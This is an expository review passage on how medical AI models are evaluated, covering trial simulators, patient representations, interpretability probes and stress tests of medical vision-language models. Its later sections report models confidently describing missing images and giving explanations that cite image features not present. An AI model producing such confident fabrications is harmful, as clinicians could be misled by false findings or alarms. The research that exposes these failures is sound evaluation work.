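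Randomisation makes the difference between groups a valid estimate of relative treatment effect, but it doesn't do the same for the change within one group. The STELLAR trial, the source of the two statin results, compared statins with each other. Rosuvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 9 percentage points more than atorvastatin. HealthFormer predicted that atorvastatin would lower it by 0.4 points more, so it got the randomised comparison wrong even though both of its predictions count as having the right direction. It did rank rosuvastatin first in a separate simulation of five lipid-lowering treatments.

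The team also tested HealthFormer on 200 participants in a nutrition trial run by the same research group. Its predictions of how each person would change over six months correlated well with the actual changes (0.78 for diastolic blood pressure). But its input included glucose readings, diet logs and clinic visits from those six months. Across the measurements with enough data, the average correlation was 0.64 with this information and 0.39 with baseline data alone. These correlations don't show whether the model can predict the diet's effect, because a forecast can be right for someone who would have improved without the diet.

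Lutsker and colleagues say that HealthFormer learns associations specific enough to test, which they fairly call "a stronger claim than ordinary forecasting, and a weaker one than causal identification". *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without outside evidence. In a simulator of health advertising, switching off all future adverts raised the predicted share of people who responded from 31% to 89%. Its developers attributed this to how people in the training data had come to be exposed to the adverts. The error was easy to spot because the result was absurd, but a plausible wrong answer would be much harder to notice.

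### Hiding the drug

A model can predict trial results fairly well without knowing anything about the drug. It may have learned how many patients with a given disease usually improve, or how large a difference from placebo such trials usually find. To separate this from knowledge of the treatment, Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, compares two versions of each model. The full version gets the whole trial description. The blind version gets the same information about the disease, patients, outcome, design and type of comparator, but none of the fields that name or describe the treatments. Interventional skill is then

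interventional skill = 1 − MSE(full) / MSE(blind)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between predicted and actual results. A score of 0.2 means that adding drug information lowers the blind version's MSE by a fifth. A score of zero means that the information doesn't help, and a negative score means that it makes the predictions worse.

Koyun took 9,996 contrasts from 7,207 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. Each contrast is the result in a treatment group minus the result in a comparator group on the trial's main outcome. In a check of 100 contrasts from the first version of the dataset, only 76 paired the groups validly, and some of the others compared two doses of the same drug. After new pairing rules, 96 of 100 were valid. The invalid pairings had inflated the best model's interventional skill, which fell from 0.39 to 0.27 on one version of the test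 after the correction.

The main test uses 878 contrasts with yes-or-no outcomes from trials that posted results in 2023 or later. One model is a gradient boosting model trained on 3,136 earlier contrasts. The other three are general language models that predict the difference between the groups from the trial description. In the table, skill is the share of squared error that a model removes compared with always predicting the average result in the training data.

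| Model | Skill, drug hidden | Skill, drug shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the registry | 0.297 | 0.211 | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.293 | 0.351 | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.356 | 0.404 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

With the drug hidden, the registry-trained model's error is 0.703 times the baseline error (1 − 0.297). With the drug shown, it is 0.789 times the baseline error. The model's interventional skill is therefore 1 − 0.789/0.703 = −0.12. An ordinary evaluation would include only the column with the drug shown, where every model beats the baseline.

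Koyun traces most of the negative score to the way this model compresses text, which makes descriptions of the drug and the outcome share the same 120 numbers. Designs without this problem scored close to zero, so the negative score doesn't mean that information about drugs is harmful. Random variation in trial results can't explain the lack of skill, since Koyun estimates that a perfect model could score 0.87. Using earlier trials of the same drug to correct the blind predictions for 246 contrasts didn't help either, and the score was −0.04 (interval −0.17 to 0.05).

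Only Sonnet clearly benefits from knowing the drug, and it still keeps about four-fifths of its skill when the drug is hidden (0.462 of 0.570). Koyun reports about two-thirds, but the values in the table imply about four-fifths.

### Swapping the groups and changing the drug

Koyun ran two further tests of how Sonnet uses the drug's name, with a fuller prompt that included the group descriptions posted with the results. The first test swapped the treatment and comparator groups, which should reverse the sign of the predicted difference. Sonnet's prediction changed sign in 86% of the 742 contrasts where the original prediction wasn't close to zero. The registry-trained model's prediction changed sign in only 7%. Sonnet's predictions therefore depend on which group gets which treatment, but a model that had learned only that active drugs tend to beat placebos could also do well on this test.

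The second test replaced the drug with an unrelated one, either the allergy drug loratadine in trials of heart and metabolic disease or the cholesterol drug ezetimibe in other trials. Sonnet's skill fell to 0.055, far below the 0.494 it reached with the drug hidden, so the drug's name affects its predictions. But in placebo-controlled trials, the average size of the predicted difference fell only from 0.186 to 0.113, about 60% of its original value, even though an allergy drug, for example, should do almost nothing for heart disease. This missed the threshold Koyun had set in advance, that the predictions should shrink by more than half. Much of the benefit Sonnet predicts seems to come from a general tendency to predict that whatever a trial tests will work.

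### Trials that a model may remember

A language model may also have read a trial's results during training. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) gave four models the designs of 675 phase 3 cancer trials without their titles, enrolment or registry numbers. Claude returned the exact registry number for 69% of them, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. Nobody can work out an eight-digit number from a trial's design, so the models must have memorised these trials. Claude's share was still 66% for trials that posted results from 2025 onwards. Testing on recent trials is therefore not enough unless they are newer than the model's training data.

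A model can recognise a trial without remembering its result. The researchers also asked the models whether each trial had finished or stopped early. The models' answers distinguished finished trials from stopped ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82, but 30% to 53% of the trials that a model remembered as stopped had actually finished. The researchers didn't ask about the size of treatment effects, so their results don't show how much memory helps in Koyun's test.

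A model's memory of a trial could raise or lower its measured interventional skill. Revealing the drug's name makes the trial easier to recognise, which would make knowledge of the drug look more useful than it is. But if the model already recognises the trial with the drug hidden, the name adds little, and the measured skill would be lower.

Koyun could test properly for memorisation only with Llama, whose training data end in December 2023. On 217 contrasts from trials that finished and posted results after that, Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 (interval −0.10 to 0.12), compared with 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) on the rest. The intervals are too wide to confirm or rule out memorisation. Later trials may also test newer drugs that Llama's training data cover less well, which would lower its score even without memorisation. With the fuller prompt, Llama scored 0.09 on both sets of trials, but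 the posted descriptions can hint at the result. The test set contains no trials from after Sonnet's training cutoff, so it is not yet known how much of Sonnet's skill of 0.20 comes from memorisation.

The blind version also has a weakness, because the rest of a trial description often reveals the drug or its class. If the patients have ulcerative colitis and have never taken a biologic drug, and the outcome is remission, the trial is probably testing an advanced therapy. Haiku guessed the drug class correctly from 45% of the blind descriptions and the exact drug from 21%, compared with about 2% and 1% by chance. The blind predictions therefore already use some information about the drug, which is why Koyun calls interventional skill a lower bound on what the treatment information contributes. Memorised results could raise the score, so it isn't a lower bound on how much pharmacology a model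 has learned.

### A blind control for HealthFormer

HealthFormer learned from measurements, not text, so it can't have memorised published trials. The greater concern is that a model could match many trials by learning only typical effect sizes. For example, readings usually fall after people start treatment for high blood pressure, whichever drug they take.

The blood pressure results give some reason for suspicion. Among the five drugs for which Lutsker and colleagues report figures when given alone, HealthFormer correctly predicted the largest fall for losartan but ranked the other four in exactly the reverse of the published order. The trials enrolled different patients, so the published order doesn't show which drug is strongest, but a model that simulates each trial's patients should still reproduce it.

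HealthFormer's untreated arm shows that adding a treatment changes the prediction, but not whether the model can distinguish one treatment from another. To test this, the team could replace all the drug and exercise tokens with a single token for "some treatment", retrain the model and repeat the 41 comparisons. The retrained model's input would show that treatment had started, but not which one. If its errors were about as large as the full version's, the 30 matches would be little evidence that HealthFormer can distinguish treatments.

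The result would need the same audit as Koyun's. A simulated participant with high LDL cholesterol who starts some treatment is probably taking a cholesterol drug, so the blind version could predict well from the participant's characteristics alone. Low interventional skill on these 41 comparisons would therefore not prove that HealthFormer ignores the drug, and the results for allopurinol and iron suggest that it doesn't. More informative tests would compare drugs in the same patients, such as the two statins in STELLAR, or include failed drugs and side effects that make a measurement worse, neither of which appears in the 41 comparisons.

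Lutsker and colleagues also propose checking HealthFormer against future trials. This would remove another doubt, that known results may have influenced how the team represented doses and built the synthetic participants, since all 41 results were already public when it made those decisions.

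## SMB-Structure: what probes of a patient representation can show

Researchers can compare HealthFormer with clinical trials because it predicts measurements that trials also report. Other medical models only compress a patient's record into a list of numbers, called a representation. A hospital can then train small predictors on those numbers for many purposes, such as predicting death or readmission.

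The company Standard Model Biomedicine released SMB-Structure, a model of this kind, in January 2026. *The Patient is not a Moving Document* (Adam, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained to predict the next word of a record treat the patient as a document to summarise. It claims that SMB-Structure also captures disease dynamics, meaning how a patient's condition changes over time.

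### Predicting tokens and predicting representations

SMB-Structure starts from an 8-billion-parameter language model, either LLaMA 3.1 or Qwen3. It converts each patient record to text, with tags that mark diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs and notes, and splits the record into a past and a future.

One training objective is next-token prediction, which FlatASCEND and TWICE also use. Adam and colleagues object that when the model predicts a future token, it can rely on the future tokens that precede it, so its representation of the past may contain little about how the disease will progress.

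The other aim is to predict the representation of the future instead of its words. Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The team hides half of the future tokens and runs the model on the rest. A small extra network, the predictor, then estimates the model's internal vector at each hidden position. The correct answers come from a second copy of the model, which reads the complete record. Training minimises

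loss = next-token loss + average of ‖predicted vector − target vector‖² over the hidden positions

The second copy changes slowly. After each training step, its weights become 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the main model's. Without this slow update, the model could make the task trivial by turning every record into the same vector, a failure called collapse. The method is attractive because a vector doesn't have to preserve every word, so the model can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact hour of a routine blood test, and keep what is predictable about the illness.

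SMB-Structure was trained on two schedules. The hybrid schedule uses both objectives from the start, while the curriculum schedule starts with next-token prediction and adds the other objective later.

The method leaves half of the future tokens visible, so Adam and colleagues' claim that it forces the model to predict the future before seeing it is only partly true. In tests with a smaller model, average AUROC on the cancer outcomes was 0.716 with next-token prediction alone, 0.728 with half of the future tokens hidden and 0.725 with all of them hidden. Hiding all of them therefore kept most of the small gain over next-token prediction.

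### What the linear probes found

To test a representation with a linear probe, researchers freeze the model, compute the vector z for each patient, and fit a simple formula such as

log odds of the outcome = w · z + b

Only the weights w and the constant b are learned for the probe. Such a simple formula adds little computation, so if it predicts well, z must already contain the relevant information in an easily readable form.

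Adam and colleagues used records of 23,319 cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and 19,402 patients in INSPECT, a Stanford dataset on pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). For the cancer patients, they cut each record at moments such as the start of a treatment or the discovery that the cancer had spread. The probes then predicted 61 later outcomes for cancer and 7 for embolism.

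For this test, the team sensibly held back 15% of the patients, left a 24-hour gap before the prediction period, and removed data from the last seven days before a death, because orders for end-of-life care would reveal the outcome. The effect of this kind of leak can be large. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) probed FlatASCEND for deaths in hospital and found an AUROC of 0.975 with the complete record but 0.914 with only the first 48 hours.

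The table shows how well the LLaMA versions of SMB-Structure predicted death among the embolism patients.

| Training method | Training data | AUROC, 30 days | AUROC, 180 days | AUROC, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | Cancer | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| Hybrid | Cancer | 0.743 | 0.733 | 0.741 |
| Curriculum | Cancer | 0.736 | 0.722 | 0.732 |
| Next token only | Cancer and embolism | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
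| Hybrid | Cancer and embolism | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.803 |
| Curriculum | Cancer and embolism | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.810 |

With both groups of patients in training, the curriculum version's AUROC for death within a year is 0.008 higher than that of next-token prediction. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the embolism results. Holding back 15% of the patients leaves about 2,900 for testing. Even if half of them had died within the year, the rule of thumb would allow a standard error of up to 0.013 for each AUROC. The models scored the same patients, so the difference between them is more certain than either AUROC, but a paired comparison is needed to measure how much more.

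The advantage of Adam and colleagues' method shrinks or stays about the same over longer time horizons, although they present a growing advantage as their clearest evidence of dynamics. They argue that static risk factors are enough for short-term predictions, whereas long-term ones need the speed and direction of the disease. To show this, they compare readmission within 30 days (0.691 against 0.677) with death within a year (0.810 against 0.802) and write that the gap widens. These are different outcomes, and the gap narrows from 0.014 to 0.008. It also narrows within each outcome, from 0.014 to 0.008 for death and from 0.014 to 0.006 for readmission. With Qwen, the gap for death stays between 0.007 and 0.009, while for readmission it shrinks from 0.023 to 0.008.

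The results for models trained only on cancer patients are a more serious problem. Adam and colleagues conclude that predicting representations teaches a model "universal dynamics of physiological change". A model that had learned such dynamics from cancer patients should do at least as well on embolism patients as one trained only to predict tokens. Instead, its representation transferred worse, with an AUROC for death 0.05 to 0.07 lower, and the Qwen versions show the same pattern. The cancer and embolism patients came from different hospitals, so the cause could be the disease or the way each hospital writes its records.

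On the cancer outcomes, the differences are small. With both groups in training, the LLaMA curriculum version had an average AUROC of 0.746 for death, compared with 0.743 for next-token prediction. The paper also credits the curriculum with fixing a conflict between the two aims, but it bases this on disease progression scores from a curriculum model trained on both groups (0.731) and a hybrid model trained on cancer alone (0.719). When both trained on cancer alone, the curriculum version scored 0.716, slightly below the hybrid.

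### Predicting representations without predicting tokens

In *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) tested the newer joint-embedding objective on its own. They trained four models with the same architecture on MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. One learned to fill in hidden medical codes. The other three learned to predict representations of scattered events, continuous stretches of the record, and the next 24 hours, respectively.

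Filling in codes gave the best probe results on all four outcomes. For death in intensive care, its AUROC was 0.774, compared with 0.757 for predicting the next 24 hours and 0.715 for the other two methods. The representations had not collapsed, and shortening the hidden stretches didn't consistently help.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because medical records differ from images. JEPA worked well on images, where a patch of pixels means little by itself and a model benefits from abstraction. An entry in a medical record, such as a diagnosis, already has a specific meaning worth keeping. Future entries also depend on doctors' decisions, so a model that predicts them well may have learned about the hospital's routines as well as the patient.

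This suggests that predicting representations is not enough by itself, which fits Adam and colleagues' decision to keep next-token prediction. It isn't a replication of SMB-Structure, though, because the models were much smaller and did not combine the two aims.

### Readable, used and true

Even a large gain on these probes would not have shown that a representation contains dynamics, because a probe can predict death fairly well from the diagnosis alone. Someone whose pancreatic cancer has spread is at high risk of dying within a year, however fast the tumour grew last month.

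A more direct test would compare patients who look the same today. Suppose two patients both have a tumour marker of 100, but one patient's has risen from 50 and the other's has fallen from 200. If a probe can tell them apart, the representation contains the direction of change. But a representation that only stored the last two readings would also pass, because a linear probe can subtract one from the other. The comparison should also include a probe fitted directly to the raw readings. If the model's representation doesn't predict the patients' later course better than those readings do, there is no reason to think it does more than store them.

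A probe supports only the claim that a piece of information can be read from a patient representation. Researchers fit the probe's weights after the model has been trained, so the model may never use what the probe finds. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information to make its own predictions. To show this, researchers have to change the information inside the model and see whether its output changes. A still stronger claim is that the information corresponds to a mechanism in the patient's body, which requires evidence about what happens to patients.

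### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only information that someone has thought to test for. Sparse autoencoders allow a broader search. They express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

Sainsbury and colleagues did this with FlatASCEND, whose internal vector h has 384 numbers. Their autoencoder has a dictionary of 3,072 features and keeps only the 16 most active:

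features = the 16 largest values of (E · h + e), with all others set to zero

reconstruction = D · features + d

Training adjusts E, e, D and d to bring the reconstruction as close to h as possible. Researchers then look at which records activate each feature. One feature in FlatASCEND responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white blood cell count. Another responded to the combination of sedatives and opioids that patients on ventilators often receive.

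*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, applied the method to another model trained on MIMIC-IV. The researchers used a language model to describe the features. They found that the health-record model groups conditions differently from the International Classification of Diseases, the standard coding system, and that some single features seem to match known syndromes. Feature activity also agreed with held-out diagnosis groups.

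This agreement is further evidence that the information can be read from the representation, but it doesn't show that the features are a fixed list of what a model encodes. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained their autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the features appeared every time. The decomposition also lost information. Probes fitted to the features predicted hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of data with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original vector and 0.864 for a count of the events in the record.

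A stable feature with a clear pattern can still have nothing to do with disease. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, catalogued 7,712 features in a model trained on the diagnoses of 502,383 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. One feature responded to diagnoses dated 1 July. Nearly all of these were self-reported, and the date was probably a placeholder for an unknown day. Moving such diagnoses to 15 June switched the feature off every time, and moving other diagnoses to 1 July switched it on in 90.6% of cases. A researcher who saw only the calendar pattern might have thought the feature represented a summer illness.

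### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a feature. Researchers run the model on one patient's record and save the value of a feature inside it. They then run the model on a second patient, replace the feature's value with the saved one, and let the rest of the calculation continue. The effect is

effect = output for the second patient with the saved value − output for the second patient unchanged

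If patching a feature changes the output, the feature influences the calculation. The ICML study used patching to test whether simple features in early layers feed into the syndrome features in later ones. Patching had measurable effects in the pairs tested, which is evidence that the model builds syndrome features from simpler ones. Visual concept ranking does something similar for image models.

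An effect also has to be larger than that of changing something at random. Sainsbury and colleagues switched off the FlatASCEND features linked to slow blood clotting and repeated their warfarin simulation. In all four experiments, the result fell within the range they got by switching off random features. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the features, because others may carry the same information. Antal and colleagues got clearer results when they added a feature to the model's internal state instead of removing one. Adding the asthma feature made the model more likely to predict asthma, even when the hidden diagnosis was something else, so the effect was not specific.

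Patching intervenes on the model rather than the patient, so it can't show what causes a patient's outcome. Suppose researchers had found an asthma feature in one of the neural networks that predicted pneumonia deaths in the 1990s, and had patched it into the network's representation of a patient without asthma. The predicted risk of death would probably have fallen, which would have shown that the network used asthma in its prediction. It would not have shown that asthma protects people, because patients with asthma died less often as a result of intensive care. Similarly, patching might locate the part of TWICE that responds to potassium chloride, but the drug would still raise potassium in real patients.

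### A ladder of evidence

*Medical World Model*, an April 2026 preprint, proposes a five-level ladder that matches each claim about a medical model to the evidence it requires. The preprint defines a medical world model by four abilities: learning a representation of the patient, modelling how that representation changes, accepting treatments as inputs, and simulating several steps ahead.

| Level | Question | Minimum evidence | Example |
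|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | What is the patient's state now? | Accurate reconstruction of held-back data | Image encoders |
| L2 | What will happen next? | Accurate forecasts on held-back data | Foresight, a health-record model |
| L3a | What will happen under treatment A? | Forecasts that match held-back patients who received A | Simulator for type 1 diabetes |
| L3b | How do treatments A and B compare? | Randomised data, causal inference or trial emulation | TRIALSCOPE, in part |
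| L4 | Which sequence of treatments is best? | A prospective randomised study | None yet |

The preprint doesn't place SMB-Structure on this ladder. By the ladder's definitions, the model belongs at L1, with some evidence towards L2. The probes forecast outcomes in held-back patients, but only single endpoints, not the course of an illness. *Clin-JEPA* (Yang, Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out that SMB-Structure uses only its encoder after training. The probe tests don't use the predictor, the only part that learned to estimate future representations, so they never check a simulated future against a real one.

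Nothing in the evaluation reaches L3a, because no treatment is varied. One probe predicts whether a patient's cancer will respond to treatment within 180 days. Patients with smaller or slower-growing tumours may respond better whichever drug they receive, so the probe could score well without any information about the drug. It therefore does not check the model's capacity to simulate "direct causal effects", although Adam and colleagues describe it that way. Hiding the drug, as Koyun did with trial simulators, would show whether information about the drug helps the prediction, but not what effect the drug has.

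The preprint calls L3a the first level of the ladder that deals with interventions, but the minimum evidence it requires is accuracy among patients who received the treatment. A model that has learned only prescribing habits can meet this requirement, just as the pneumonia model was accurate for asthma patients under their usual care. L3a is better understood as forecasting for the kinds of patients who already receive the treatment.

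L3b is harder to satisfy by habit alone. TRIALSCOPE used medical records to simulate eleven lung cancer trials, and its estimates matched the published result in all nine that had one for comparison. In the preprint, this counts as only partial evidence because matching a trial's average effect doesn't show that a simulator can compare two treatments for one patient. The strongest prospective evidence it identifies comes from two small randomised trials in type 1 diabetes, with 28 and 72 participants, which tested simulators that guide insulin treatment. The share of time that participants' glucose was in the target range rose by 7 and 5 percentage points. Insulin is an unusually favourable case because its effect on glucose is well understood and sensors measure the result almost continuously.

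### Adding treatments

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated SMB-Structure only with linear probes, that their data come from two institutions, and that their method needs two passes through the model at each training step. They advise against clinical use without prospective evaluation and checks for fairness between groups. They next plan to build a version that takes treatments as inputs, which they hope to use to answer counterfactual questions and choose treatments.

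Other teams have already built such models. Yang and colleagues keep the predictor after training and give it each hour's treatments, so that it can simulate an intensive care patient's state up to 48 hours ahead. They found that they had to train the predictor and encoder together. Over 48 hours, its predictions degraded by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.23 to 1.36 when they trained the two separately.

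Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the treatments further in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*. They matched treated patients with similar untreated ones, simulated giving the untreated patients the treatment, and compared the simulated changes with the observed differences between the groups. Across five kinds of treatment, including antibiotics and sedatives, the average correlation was 0.40 when the simulated and observed treatments were the same and 0.25 when they differed, so the model distinguishes between treatments to some extent.

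But Lee and colleagues warn that these simulations are not estimates of causal effects. Confounding by indication can also bias the observed differences, and a model could match them better by reproducing the bias. A version of SMB-Structure with treatment inputs would have the same problem, though researchers could at least run the test that TWICE failed, which checks whether the wrong drug makes the simulated patient worse.

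## Stress tests of medical language models

Koyun hid the drug from language models to measure how much it contributed to their predictions of trial results. Researchers can do the same with medical images. Many language models can now answer exam-style questions that combine a short patient description, one or more images and several possible answers. A correct answer may come from reading the image, but it may also come from the description, a pattern in the answer options, or training data that included the question.

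In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft ran six stress tests to tell these apart. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in June 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2, a weaker open model. The main questions came from image quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

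### Answering without the image

In the first test, the team removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions. In the second, the team removed the images from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without images for the five stronger models.

| Model | NEJM | JAMA | NEJM, image required |
|---|---|---|---|
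| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 → 66.5 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

The small losses on JAMA reflect the benchmark rather than a fault in the models. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone, which makes JAMA a poor test of image reading.

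Without images, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly, whereas random guessing among five options would give about 35. The question text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and does not indicate the right option, so the extra correct answers must come from a shortcut, such as memory of the published quiz or a pattern in the options. Some may come from knowing which diseases are common, which is real medical knowledge, but the benchmark still counts a guess made this way as a reading of the image.

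Images raised GPT-5's score by 29 points, so the model does use them, but the score overstates how many it can read. If GPT-5 guesses as well when it can't read an image as it does when the image is missing, a score of 66.3% would mean that it read about 46% of the images. Assuming random guessing instead would give 58%.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the safest response when an image is missing, but it earns no credit on the benchmark. All the prompts told the models to reply only with one of the options, so the other models may have answered partly because of that instruction.

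In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about missing images in 20 categories, with no extra instructions. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The team calls such a description a mirage. When the team added instructions common in benchmark testing, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from missing images were also biased towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could cause a false alarm.

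On six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. This ratio overstates how well the models can answer without images because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 60% with images and 20% without them on five-option questions keeps a third of its accuracy by chance alone. Asadi and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every large model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording and structure of those questions evidently reveal many of the answers.

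Memorisation can't explain everything either. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models on Spain's specialty entrance exams from January 2026, which were too new for the models to have memorised. The odds of a correct answer on image questions were about a third of those on other questions when the model received the image, and about a ninth when it didn't. A model that answers 95% of the other questions correctly would therefore answer about 86% of the image questions correctly with the images and 68% without them. The images clearly helped, but the text of these questions also contained a lot of information.

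### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the most that a model can lose on average by ignoring the image is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the answer is "yes" half the time, ignoring the image adds 1 bit to the average loss per question. If questions with that wording have the answer "yes" 95% of the time, it adds only 0.29 bits, so training puts much less pressure on the model to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to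 decline to answer in those cases.

The team retrained ten models on questions paired with blank and wrong images, where the correct response was to decline. The share of mirages on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the retrained models also sometimes declined when the image was valid. Across four training runs of one model, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% of valid images, and the upper end would be hard to accept in a clinic.

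### Changing the options and swapping the image

Gu and colleagues used the same 175 questions for two tests of the answer options. The first changed only their order. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%. The team concludes that models rely on the position of the options. With images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which the team says may be chance. But GPT-5's fall was ten questions and its rise was eight, so chance could explain both. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a later audit of shortcuts in six image benchmarks, runs each original and edited version 20 times per model, which makes such differences easier to interpret.

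The other options test gives clearer results. The team replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions.

| GPT-5, wrong options replaced | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without image | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| With image | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

Replacing the wrong options with unrelated ones made the questions easier when GPT-5 had the images, because unrelated options are easy to rule out. Without the images, its accuracy fell to exactly chance. If GPT-5 had preferred the correct diagnosis because it is common, it should have kept some of its advantage after the replacement, so the clue was probably in the combination of options. That combination might identify a quiz in the training data, or the quiz writers might have chosen wrong options that resemble the right one. The test does not distinguish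 between these explanations.

Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's accuracy without images to 42.9%, so the model was not choosing "Unknown" to abstain. Gu and colleagues report the same pattern for all models, but o3's accuracy fell to 34.3%, possibly because it sometimes chose "Unknown".

In the fifth test, the team swapped the image in each of 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3 from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%. The team attributes the falls to learned links between images and answers. That explanation seems too harsh on GPT-5. If it had ignored the new images and repeated its old answers, it would have scored at most 16.7%, so it changed many answers correctly. The new images may also have been harder to read, as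 the team acknowledges. It would help to know how many errors repeated the old answer, because those suggest a shortcut.

The sixth test examined the models' explanations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. The researchers read the explanations and found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model based its answer on the image.

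### Changing one fact in a cancer patient's record

Turk (2026) applied the same idea to text in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*. The test uses the records of 224 patients prepared for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on cancer treatment. A program changes one fact in a record, and the model recommends treatments for both versions. A second language model then scores the change in recommendations using a rule that Turk wrote before testing any model. An update in the expected direction scores 1, a partial update or an acknowledgement of the changed fact without an update scores 0.5, and no change scores 0. The average is the Causal Sensitivity Score.

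In one case, the original record lists a breast or stomach cancer as HER2-positive, meaning the tumour has high levels of a protein that certain drugs target. The program changes "HER2-positive" to "HER2-negative". The model should then stop recommending trastuzumab, pertuzumab, tucatinib and trastuzumab deruxtecan. It scores 1 if it drops all HER2-targeted drugs, 0.5 if it drops some or only expresses doubt, and 0 if it still recommends them all.

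Even this rule is open to dispute. Regulators have approved trastuzumab deruxtecan for some breast cancers with low HER2 levels, which doctors have traditionally called HER2-negative, so a model might have a good reason to keep the drug. Turk acknowledges that no independent clinician has reviewed the rules.

The program makes five kinds of change:

| Change to the record | Changed cases scored | Range across six models |
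|---|---|---|
| Reverse a tumour marker, such as HER2 | 129 | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| Add a treatment that failed | 269 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Delete mentions of tumour markers | 80 | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Add or remove surgery | 306 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Change the cancer's stage | 5 | 0.30 to 1.00 |

For comparison, Turk used the Consensus Match Score, which mainly measures how many of the expert-agreed treatments a model recommends. A model can score well by always recommending the standard treatment for the patient's type of cancer, whatever else is in the record.

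| Model | Causal Sensitivity Score (rank) | Consensus Match Score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.473 (1) | 0.480 (6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.439 (2) | 0.548 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.432 (3) | 0.595 (2) |
| GPT-5 | 0.427 (4) | 0.610 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.394 (5) | 0.575 (3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.309 (6) | 0.575 (4) |

Turk describes the two rankings as nearly opposite. Their correlation is −0.49, but with only six models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about a third of the time. Removing Grok weakens the correlation to −0.10. The result for GPT-5.4 is more solid, because the model is well behind the others on sensitivity but matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 on consensus.

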